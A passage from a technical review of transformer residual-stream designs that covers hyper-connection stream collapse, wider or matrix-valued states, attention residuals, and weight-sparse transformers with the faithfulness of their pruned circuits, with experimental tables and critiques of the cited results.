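Column i of D_s is the direction of feature i in stream s, and its length shows how strongly the feature appears there. A feature that exists in only one stream has columns of almost zero length for the other three. Alimaskina and colleagues assigned each feature to the stream where its column was longest. In the earliest layers, most features went to one stream. From layer 4 onward, most went to a different stream, which was also the one that dominated reading and writing.

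This way of counting probably exaggerates the concentration. A feature with column lengths of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 counts entirely toward the first stream, although all four carry it. Unless researchers rescale the streams first, a stream with larger values also needs longer columns to rebuild it, so the feature counts may partly repeat the finding about the streams' lengths.

The imbalance was worst with two streams and milder with 16, but even with 16 the model used them very unevenly.

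### Whether mixing matters

In the same models, the mixing matrices were close to the identity after the first few layers, so the streams exchanged little. Alimaskina and colleagues then trained models with the mixing fixed at the identity except in every sixth layer. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. The medium model's improvement is small, but measured in loss, it is more than three times the gap between the best and worst of five ordinary runs. On a different collection of web text, the medium model improved from 57.32 to 53.94 and the large one got worse, from 50.95 to 55.15, so mixing may matter more than the main test suggests.

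*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) added streams to an already trained language model and then trained only the new weights. Fixing the mixing at the identity lowered the loss with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams.

These results seem to contradict Xie and colleagues, who attributed 0.022 of the original hyper-connections' 0.027 reduction in loss to mixing. But they added the components one at a time, starting with mixing, and did not report a test of learned reading and writing without mixing. When they tested mixing alone, every sublayer read the plain average of the streams and wrote equally to all of them. A doubly stochastic matrix would have had no effect there, because it leaves the average unchanged. The gain must have come from something only unconstrained matrices can do, such as weakening or strengthening old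 content.

### Breaking the symmetry

If the streams collapse because they start out identical, making them slightly different at the start might prevent it. Alimaskina and colleagues' remedy, Learned Stream Scaling, multiplies each copy of the embedding by its own list of d learned numbers, which all start close to 1. This adds 3,072 parameters to the medium model. The streams' lengths became much more even. Perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.29 in the large one.

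They also suggest that mixing becomes more useful once the streams differ, but the evidence is inconsistent. With Learned Stream Scaling, fixing most of the mixing at the identity raised the large model's perplexity from 24.29 to 24.36 in mHC-lite and from 22.78 to 24.35 in standard mHC, but lowered the medium model's perplexity from 26.08 to 25.74 in standard mHC. More even stream lengths also don't prove that the features are spread more evenly, since four streams of equal length could all hold the same features.

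### Removing streams and restoring them

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested directly whether streams can stand in for each other. They trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They first ran it normally and saved its streams, along with its read, write and mixing weights. Then they set two streams to zero at one layer, kept the saved weights fixed, and measured the KL divergence between the new output and the original. Finally they restored one of the two streams and measured again:

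recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream restored) / (KL with both removed)

If removing both streams gives a KL divergence of 2 nats and restoring one brings it down to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. These are the averages over all layers:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream (%) | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40 | 58.69 |
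| 0 and 2 | 80.61 | 74.78 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14 | 66.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47 | 81.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56 | 82.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80 | 71.51 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since restoring either one undoes most of the damage. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovers 15.86 percentage points more than restoring stream 1, even though the two scored as fairly alike on a standard similarity measure. The gap is even larger when stream 1 is paired with stream 0 or 2, so stream 1 seems to contribute the least.

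A rough calculation helps interpret these percentages. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams contributed equally large but unrelated vectors to the output, removing both would produce twice the KL divergence of removing one, and each recovery would be 50%. If they contributed the same vector, removing both would produce four times the divergence, and each recovery would be 75%. By this standard, streams 0 and 2 look much more like copies. The two recoveries also add up to well over 100% in the other pairs, which suggests some duplication in those pairs too. The comparison is only approximate because zeroing half of the state is not a small change.

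If two streams held different parts of one computation, we would expect some pairs in which restoring either stream alone fails and the model needs both. Peng and colleagues found no such pair. However, their model passed a basic knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, and a stronger model might have more to divide among its streams.

### Giving the streams different objectives

*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) used two training objectives to encourage the streams to carry different information. The researchers added two or four streams to a pretrained ModernBERT, a transformer that turns text into vectors and can be used for search. They then fine-tuned it at once on lexical matching, which finds passages that contain the same words as the query, and semantic matching, which finds passages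 with a similar meaning.

In the specialized models, each objective used only its own half of the streams after the last layer. In the control models, both objectives used the average of all the streams. The table shows the average score on 13 search datasets, where a perfect ranking of the relevant passages would score 1:

| Model size | Streams | Shared streams | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|
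| Base | 2 | 0.4310 | 0.4486 |
| Base | 4 | 0.4410 | 0.4529 |
| Large | 2 | 0.4574 | 0.4667 |
| Large | 4 | 0.4573 | 0.4748 |

A base model with one ordinary stream, trained on both objectives, scored 0.4315. Adding a second stream therefore helped only when that stream had its own objective.

At the base size, with either number of streams, the specialized models did better on the same nine of the 13 datasets and worse on the other four. Those four are also the only datasets where a model trained only for lexical matching beats one trained only for semantic matching. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from keeping the lexical objective from interfering with semantic matching, rather than from improving both kinds of matching.

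The streams diverged mainly in the last layers. In the base model with two specialized streams, their cosine similarity fell to about 0.3 in the final layer. With four streams, similarity fell to about 0.26 between streams that served different objectives but stayed at about 0.99 between streams that served the same one. So the four streams held only two distinct vectors, one for each objective. In the control models, the streams remained very similar throughout.

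In the last layers of the specialized models, the mixing matrices also moved toward the identity, as we would expect from the algebra of differences. Agarwal and colleagues then retrained the four-stream base models without mixing. Shared streams scored 0.4415 and separate ones 0.4546, so the benefit came from how the sublayers read and wrote.

Even the specialized streams were not isolated from each other. The last MLPs read mostly from the lexical streams and wrote mostly to the semantic ones. The semantic streams therefore contained more than what the semantic part of the model had computed.

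In these small models, extra room alone did not clearly separate the streams. The streams became more balanced when they started out slightly different, and they carried clearly different information when training gave them different objectives. But a search model with two objectives is a convenient case, because a language model that only predicts the next token has no obvious second objective to assign.

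### A much larger model

Zhao and colleagues, at Huawei, examined the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two models. It has 43 layers and a width of 4,096, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 25,000 times as many as Alimaskina and colleagues' medium model. Its streams also start out identical, and none has its own objective, yet no single stream became dominant.

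To measure how widely a sublayer spreads its reading or writing, Zhao and colleagues converted its weights into shares p₁ to p₄ that sum to 1 and calculated an effective number of streams:

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

This gives 4 if the shares are equal and 1 if one stream has everything. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. These numbers do not necessarily mean that a sublayer uses two streams equally, since shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9.

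The stream with the largest share changed with depth. For reading, stream 0 or 1 had the largest share in 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first 22 layers, and stream 2 or 3 did in 36 of the 42 sublayers after that. The streams also pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.404 after the first layer, although they became more similar again toward the output.

Even the less-used streams mattered. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the three largest read weights or the three largest write weights for each token, perplexity rose by at most 2.7%. Keeping only two raised it by 12% to 14%. Limiting writes to two streams lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems from 95.75% to 58.15%.

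Mixing was again close to the identity in the second half of the network, and replacing it there with the exact identity raised perplexity by only 1.9%, compared with 41% in the first half. This test is harsher than Alimaskina and colleagues' because the model had no chance to adapt to the replacement. The 41% increase therefore doesn't show that early mixing is necessary, and Hy4 Preview doesn't use it.

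When Zhao and colleagues replaced each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by just 0.2%. At a given sublayer, about nine in ten tokens in a text had the same leading stream. The routing thus depends mainly on the sublayer rather than the token, so interpretability researchers might be able to calculate approximate virtual weights from average routing weights instead of recalculating them for every token.

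It is unclear why this model avoided the collapse. It differs from the small models in size, training methods, and the amount and variety of its training data, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The small studies' claim that one stream takes over doesn't apply to every model, and streams can partly separate without being deliberately encouraged to.

A low cosine similarity also does not show that the streams hold different features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and one stream holds them at strengths of 1 and 0.2 while another holds them at 0.2 and 1. Both streams contain both features, but their cosine similarity is only 0.38. Zhao and colleagues measured directions and routing, not features. Training a crosscoder on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the model's streams rescaled to equal length, would show how many of the crosscoder's features appear in only one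 stream.

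## Widening the stream, or keeping every layer's output

Hyper-connections give a model several copies of the stream, but each sublayer still reads a single mixture of them. Other recent designs widen the stream without widening the layers, or store each sublayer's output separately until a later one reads it. These changes improve the model's predictions, as they should if the ordinary stream is too narrow for what the model has to carry. However, most of the benefit comes from the first doubling of the stream, and we can't tell from a lower loss whether features overlap less.

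### A wide state around narrow layers

Doubling the width of an ordinary transformer's residual stream also doubles the width of every sublayer's input and output. If the heads and neurons grow in proportion, the sublayers need about four times as many weights, so it would be hard to tell whether a better loss came from the wider stream or the extra weights.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, separated the two widths. Their layers keep the usual width d, while a wider vector h, with D dimensions, carries information from one block of layers to the next. At the start of a block, a learned matrix R reads the wide vector:

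x = R h

The block's layers use x as an ordinary residual stream and add their outputs to it. Once they have turned x into y, a second learned matrix W writes the result back, and a normalization step keeps the total from growing:

h ← Norm(h + W y)

By default, D is twice d and the model has four blocks. A 12-layer model of width 768 therefore has three layers per block and passes 1,536 numbers from one block to the next. The extra matrices raise its parameter count from 138 million to 150 million and make training about 8% slower.

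This arrangement could reduce interference, because each block reads the wide vector through a d-dimensional view. Anything outside that view stays in h and can't interfere with the block's layers. Inside a block, though, all the sublayers still share a narrow stream.

Wang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 70 million to 626 million parameters, and fitted a curve to their losses. From this curve, they estimate that an ordinary transformer needs 1.30 times as much computation as one with the wider state to reach a validation loss of 3.00. They also trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them used per token, on 500 billion tokens. The wider state lowered its training loss by 0.0208 nats and its validation loss by 0.0180, and raised its average accuracy on 12 tests from 64.24% to 65.38%.

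### How much of the gain comes from width

The design changes more than the width. It adds normalization between blocks and new matrices to train, and either could lower the loss by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore trained versions of the 12-layer model with only some of the changes:

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 138.4 | 3.1941 |
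| Normalization between blocks only | 138.4 | 3.1714 |
| Outer state 0.75 times the layers' width | 142.9 | 3.1735 |
| Outer state as wide as the layers | 144.3 | 3.1573 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 147.3 | 3.1450 |
| Twice as wide | 150.2 | 3.1300 |
| 3 times as wide | 156.1 | 3.1242 |
| 4 times as wide | 162.0 | 3.1251 |

Making the outer state twice as wide as the layers, rather than equally wide, lowers the loss by 0.027. The wider version uses 2.7% more computation, but judging by how the ordinary models improve with size, that would account for only about 0.005 of the drop, so width does matter. An outer state narrower than the layers does no better than normalization alone, even with 4.5 million more parameters. Beyond double width the gains are small, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of them to the additional parameters.

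But going from equal to double width provides only 28% to 46% of the total improvement across the five model sizes. In the three largest models, adding normalization alone helped at least as much as doubling the width. The headline figure of 1.30 measures the effect of the whole design, so it overstates how scarce width is.

The model also has to learn what to read. When Wang and colleagues froze R and W at random values, the double-width model's loss was 3.1614, worse than that of the equal-width model with trained matrices. The model also has to access the wide state often enough. A model with a single block, which reads the wide state once and writes to it once, had a loss of 3.1877, hardly better than an ordinary transformer's.

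Elhage and colleagues' bandwidth argument implies that the shortage should get worse with depth, because more neurons have to communicate through the same stream. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They kept the layers' width at 512 and varied the depth from 8 to 128 layers. At each depth, doubling the outer state lowered the loss by between 0.012 and 0.028 nats, with no steady trend. This is some evidence against the argument, but it isn't decisive, because in a 128-layer model with eight blocks, 32 sublayers share each narrow stream before anything reaches the wide one.

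The design also doesn't reduce the overlap that is certain to exist among the directions for the model's 100,352 vocabulary tokens, because the model projects the wide state back down to d dimensions before making a prediction. Liu and colleagues' finding that error falls in inverse proportion to width may therefore still hold, even though doubling the outer state helped so little.

### Storing the stream as a matrix

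Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, replaced the stream's vector with a matrix that works as an outer-product memory, an idea from the 1970s. To store a vector v in such a memory M, one chooses a key k and adds their outer product, a table that contains every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k:

M ← M + v kᵀ

Multiplying M by a key retrieves the vector stored under it. Suppose the memory holds a under the key (1, 0) and b under the key (0, 1). Reading with (1, 0) returns a. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, reading with (1, 0) returns a + 0.6b. This is the interference formula again, except that the overlap is now between keys and the unwanted signal, 0.6b, is a whole vector.

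A memory with keys of length m can store up to m vectors without interference. Longer keys enlarge the memory without lengthening the vectors written to it and read from it. Mak and Flanigan report that they can scale the residual stream's size independently of the model's computation and parameter count, and that a larger stream improves performance.

Their model reached the same loss as a standard transformer with 58% fewer FLOPs (arithmetic operations), 25% fewer parameters and 41% fewer training tokens. The reduction in FLOPs mostly follows from the other two, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and 0.75 × 0.59 is 0.44, a reduction of about 56%. The 58% reduction is still much larger than the 23% that corresponds to Wang and colleagues' factor of 1.30. However, the matrix changes how the model stores and retrieves information as well as how much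 it can hold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### A second stream used for storage

Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, trained masked diffusion models with one to four streams, using a form of hyper-connections. A masked diffusion model receives text with some tokens hidden and predicts all the hidden ones in parallel, using the text on both sides. The models had about 337 million parameters and were trained on 3.5 billion tokens.

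Compared with an ordinary residual stream, one stream with a learned write strength lowered perplexity on the hidden tokens by 2.50%, and two streams lowered it by 5.71%. Using three or four streams instead of two lowered it by only about another half a percent, so doubling the state gave most of the benefit, as it did with hierarchical residuals. On four other collections of text, two streams gave the largest average reduction, 5.13%, compared with 4.78% for three streams and 4.13% for four.

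Alimaskina and colleagues also examined what the second stream did. In the middle layers it looked almost idle, providing 6% of what sublayers read and receiving 3% of what they wrote. But it still held useful information, and later layers started reading from it again. Replacing its contents at the ninth of 16 layers with those from after the first layer raised the loss by at most 0.006 nats. Swapping its contents between tokens did far more damage, and restoring each token's own early state repaired at least 95% of it.

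The model thus kept an early version of each token's vector in one stream while it gathered information in the other. In a single stream, everything the middle layers wrote would have been added to that early version. This is good evidence that extra capacity can keep information apart, though the model separated an earlier state from a later one rather than one feature from another.

It also suggests caution about streams that seem unused in other models, since having few reads and writes may preserve their contents. The pattern was weaker in models that predict the next token. With three or four streams, these models read more from the preserved stream in the middle layers and changed it earlier. With two streams, they kept reading from it throughout.

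### Dilution and attention over depth

*Attention Residuals*, by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI (2026), changes how layers read what earlier ones wrote instead of enlarging the state. The paper addresses dilution, in which each output becomes a smaller part of the ordinary stream as the stream grows. If 100 sublayers each write a vector of length 1 in unrelated directions, the stream's length is about 10, so each output is about a tenth as long as the stream. A later sublayer that needs one of these outputs has to separate it from the other 99. When later layers write longer vectors, as they do in GPT-2 XL, they dilute the early outputs further.

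With attention residuals, the model keeps the embedding and every sublayer's output as separate vectors v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. Each new sublayer has a learned query vector w, which is the same for every token. The model normalizes each stored vector, takes its inner product with w and applies a softmax to the scores:

weight of source i = exp(w · Norm(v_i)) / Σ exp(w · Norm(v_j)), summed over all sources j

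The sublayer's input is the sum of the stored vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This is the same operation that an attention head uses to combine information from different tokens, applied here across layers.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, w is (1.5, 0.5), and the model has so far stored an embedding, one attention output and one MLP output:

| Source | Stored vector | Normalized | Score | Weight | Contribution |
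|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Attention | (4, −4) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.26 | (1.04, −1.04) |
| MLP | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.04 | (−0.07, 0.07) |

The next sublayer receives (1.67, −0.26), whereas an ordinary stream would give it the sum, (3, −1). The MLP's output has nearly disappeared from the input without any sublayer having to write its negative. The output is still stored, so a later sublayer with a different query could retrieve it.

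In the Kimi Team's experiments, this lowered the loss of a 16-layer model from 1.766 to 1.737. Simpler versions show where the gain came from:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1.766 |
| Last eight outputs and the embedding only | 1.764 |
| Two sources, the embedding and the sum of all outputs | 1.757 |
| All outputs, with weights that are the same for every token | 1.749 |
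| All outputs, with weights that depend on the token | 1.737 |

Keeping the embedding separate provides about a third of the improvement alone, so dilution probably made the embedding, among other things, hard to read. Letting a sublayer choose freely among recent outputs hardly helps if it can't reach older ones.

The learned weights were highest for the immediately preceding output, but there were also some long-range connections. The embedding kept a noticeable weight at every depth, particularly in the inputs to attention. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in hyper-connections.

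### Blocks, and use in large models

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, and when the layers are spread over many machines, the outputs must also be sent between them. The Kimi Team therefore uses a block version, which sums the outputs within each block of consecutive sublayers. Later sublayers select from these sums, the embedding and the running total of their own block.

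This version needs far fewer sources and loses little accuracy. In the largest of the five models compared, the loss was 1.719 with an ordinary stream, 1.693 with about eight blocks, and 1.692 with every output separate. An ordinary model would need about 1.25 times as much compute to match the block version. Storing each output separately instead of in a few partial sums therefore gained almost nothing in performance, although separate outputs would be more useful to a researcher.

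The team also trained a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its 54 sublayers form nine blocks, which together with the embedding make ten sources. The sizes of the layers' outputs rose and fell from block to block instead of growing steadily with depth. The model was at least as accurate as the same model without attention residuals on all 15 tests, with gains from zero on MMLU-Pro to 7.5 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Attention residuals added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to text generation time.

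Other developers have adopted the block version. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with eight sublayers per block. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines attention residuals with four parallel streams in models of up to 17.4 billion parameters.

### Single outputs or running totals

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, argue that attention residuals stop being selective in deep models. In a 28-layer model they trained, the largest weight that deep layers gave to any source was only about 0.2. They attribute this to the sources being running totals. Neighboring totals differ by only one layer's output, so they get nearly the same score. When they instead used the change that each layer or block makes as the source, the largest weight was about 0.6.

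The equations in the Kimi Team's original paper, however, define each source except the embedding as the output of a single sublayer, not a running total. The block version adds up only the outputs within one block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describe the sources in the same way. Two completed blocks have no outputs in common, so Luo and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to the design as published.

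In Luo and colleagues' own reimplementation, attention residuals had a perplexity of 18.58 at 7.6 billion parameters, worse than the ordinary transformer's 17.43, while their alternative reached 16.00. By contrast, the Kimi Team and Wang and colleagues both found that attention residuals improved on the ordinary stream at every size they tested. Training length may explain part of the difference, since the 7.6-billion-parameter models were trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens and the Kimi Team's smallest model on 38.7 billion. A largest weight of 0.2 is also not quite uniform, since an equal share among more than 20 sources would be below 0.05.

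The sharper weights in Luo and colleagues' design are less selective than they look. Their model keeps the ordinary stream and adds the weighted mixture on top of it, so each source enters a sublayer's input with a total weight of

1 + α

where α is the softmax weight. A source with α = 0.6 counts 1.6 times, and one with α = 0 still counts once. The sublayer receives everything that an ordinary one would, with some parts amplified. The Kimi Team's version replaces the stream, so a low weight there really does remove most of a source.

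### What a researcher can read from the weights

With attention residuals, researchers can see how much weight a sublayer gives each earlier output for each token. In an ordinary transformer every output has a weight of one, so finding out which ones matter takes further experiments. But a weight alone doesn't measure how much an output contributes. In the example above, the attention output has a weight of only 0.26 but contributes more than the embedding because its vector is longer. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector accounts for this, but still doesn't show which parts of the input the sublayer responds to.

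The separation also ends at the moment of reading. The model adds the selected vectors together in d dimensions, and the sublayer applies a single read matrix to the sum. For a neuron that writes along v and a later one that reads along u, the virtual weight becomes

α × (u · v)

Like the routing factors in hyper-connections, α scales the useful and harmful connections between two sublayers together. It is more flexible than the factors of four streams because each pair of sublayers can have its own α. To prevent outputs from overlapping, each source would need its own part of the read matrix, as in the disentangled transformer.

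*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) divides the query into several heads, so that different groups of dimensions can come from different layers. When the Kimi Team tried this with 16 heads, the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. The team's conclusion that a layer's output is useful as a whole or not at all goes too far, because the groups were fixed sets of dimensions and features usually lie along directions that span several groups.

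Selection can also create a new kind of interference. *Dual Attention Residuals* points out that the same output vector supplies the content and determines its own weight. If a feature lies partly along a later sublayer's query, it changes the weight of everything else in that output. Normalization also lets one feature rescale the others in the ordinary stream, but it applies one factor to the whole stream and doesn't change which layers a sublayer reads.

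Nobody seems to have measured feature overlap or interference weights in hierarchical residuals, residual matrix transformers or attention residuals. Wang and colleagues say they don't know what information their wide state preserves or how it improves learning. The lower losses show that the models benefited from more capacity or better access to earlier outputs. A model might use extra dimensions to spread out the features it already has, which would reduce interference, or to store additional features, which would leave the stream as crowded as before.

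Attention residuals might help most with erasure. In GELU-4L, later heads have to cancel an earlier head's output. With attention residuals, the final reading could instead give that output a low weight, and direct logit attribution would then include the reduction. But each weight applies to a whole attention sublayer, or to a whole block in the version that large models use. If one head's output is useful and that of another head in the same sublayer is not, a later sublayer still has to cancel the unwanted output.

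## Sparse weights on a shared stream

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) left the residual stream as it is and restricted the layers around it. They trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the stream's dimensions. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. The layers in each model still share one stream, since any neuron may use any dimension. But the stream is very wide for what it has to hold, so their success is weaker evidence about crowded streams.

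### Why sparse weights reduce interference

Suppose four early neurons write to a stream of width 3 and four later neurons read from it. The table shows their virtual weights, with each neuron's write or read weights in parentheses:

| Reader | A (1, 0, 0) | B (0, 2, 0) | C (0, 0, 1) | D (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
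| S (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 16 virtual weights are exactly zero because each connects two neurons that have no dimension in common. If every neuron used all three dimensions, a virtual weight would be exactly zero only by coincidence.

There are more writers than dimensions, so C and D share a dimension. If R needs only C, R's weight of −2 from D is interference, as large as the useful weight. Sparse weights make interference rarer, but not necessarily smaller. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity leaves no interference weights. That seems too strong, because the OpenAI paper reports that in harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several units that also do other things.

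Rotating the stream would make the read and write weights dense without changing any virtual weight. Sparse weights therefore have the second benefit of giving the stream's individual dimensions a meaning, which they lack in an ordinary stream.

If a fraction f of the weights is nonzero and their positions are random, two neurons have an average of d × f² dimensions in common, and the share of virtual weights that are not zero is about

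1 − e^(−d f²)

If the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and 1 in 500 weights is nonzero, each neuron reads from or writes to about four dimensions, and only 0.8% of virtual weights are nonzero. If 1 in 10 weights is nonzero, practically all virtual weights are nonzero. The weights must therefore be extremely sparse for most virtual weights to be zero.

### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues train their models on Python code. Most of the models have eight layers and a width of 2,048. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they keep shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

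They also zero three quarters of the activations wherever a sublayer reads or writes. They leave one table dense. It gives each token a direct score for every possible next token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which. Training can set each entry of this table separately, so there is less reason for harmful weights to arise like the one from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' model.

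To isolate circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a neuron, one dimension of a head's query, key or value, or one stream dimension that a sublayer reads or writes. They gave each node a switch that, when off, freezes the node at its average activation over the training text. They then used an optimizer to search for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task loss at 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

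The 16-fold difference is in the number of connections in these circuits, averaged over the tasks. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task.

Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

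At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and loss. But nobody has kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list doing so as a challenge in late 2026.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. It starts at the opening token, a parenthesis followed by a quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP read this token's embedding. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it shows where a string begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each neuron writes its value to its own dimension of the stream.

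A much later attention head uses the first value as a key and the second as a value. The query at the last token is effectively constant, so the head attends to the token with the highest key, which is the opening quote. It copies the second value from there to the last token. A positive value favors a closing double quote, and a negative one favors a closing single quote.

The two neurons and the head's two dimensions have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, so a researcher could check them all. A single neuron in a dense model of width 2,048 has 4,096 connections.

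In another circuit, which counts how deeply a list is nested, attention in layers 2 and 3 writes the nesting depth to the same dimension of the residual stream. When Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution, the model's loss rose by 0.004 nats, but when they replaced it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007. The two layers were mostly writing the same information, so adding their outputs did little to make the dimension harder to interpret.

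This circuit averages the number of opening brackets over the text, so a long list should dilute the count. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

### Whether the circuits are real

That prediction held in the unpruned model, but not every pruned circuit describes the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer versions on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one, this time counted in nodes. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did. The dense model's stream was 128 wide, while the sparse models' streams were 1,024 to 4,096 wide, so the comparison does not separate the effect of sparse weights from that of a wider stream.

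Drori then used the pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Selective deletion of nodes had produced behavior that the full model had no reason to learn.

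Circuits for sensible tasks could also give a misleading picture of the full model. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. One node was active on male names before pruning and on female names afterward.

The clearest test used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should end in "him". Because the prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model, with a width of 3,072, got 81% of those cases right.

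Normalization may be partly responsible. Deleting nodes shortens the stream vector, so normalization amplifies whatever is left, which can make a few nodes appear sufficient. When Drori held the scale fixed, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the model with width 3,072 but worse in the model with width 1,024.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. One reader replied that they had generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Another had seen the same problem in parameter decomposition and suggested letting an adversary choose which of the remaining nodes to delete, so that a circuit can't depend on one lucky combination.

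Instead of pruning, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse one, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most of the nonzero weights therefore remain unexplained, though the rules could depend only on the text's tokens and so would miss more abstract functions.

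### Making trained models sparse

Removing weights after training takes much less compute, but it doesn't necessarily have the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained the rest. The circuits for recognizing a class of object then had about three or nine times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. Counting connections can therefore make a sparse model look simpler merely because it has fewer connections everywhere, so the 16-fold figure calls for some caution, although Drori's replication did count nodes.

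The formula for virtual weights may explain why Zhang's result differs. The classifier's stream is 768 dimensions wide. With 10% of the weights left in random positions, two neurons would share nearly eight dimensions on average, so almost every virtual weight would still be nonzero.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the original model by approximating each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates new units between the two matrices, and each unit has few inputs and outputs. On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from exact factorizations with dense matrices, so the advantage did not come from factorizing alone.

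Sparse connections can also run directly between features. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, replaced the MLPs of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, with cross-layer transcoders like those in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs. A similar set of features represents the attention outputs. Every virtual weight V_ij between two features has a switch M_ij that is either 0 or 1, and leaving out biases, a later feature's activation is

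a_i = σ(Σ M_ij V_ij a_j)

where σ is the transcoder's nonlinear function. Training learns the features and the switches together, with a penalty for every switch that is on. Unlike in an attribution graph, two features are connected on every prompt or on none.

With about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable. But the replacement reproduced the original activations poorly, and many features never activated. The replacement also used the original model's attention patterns. Drori doubted that the result offered much more insight than sorting ordinary virtual weights by size, and expected obvious gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

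Switching off individual virtual weights removes the rank limit imposed by the bottleneck, as it does in Arora and colleagues' toy model. A successful version would therefore show that sparse connections can approximate the model's computation, not that the original stream is easy to read. The approximation might also reach the same output through different steps. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps.

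### Connections or addresses

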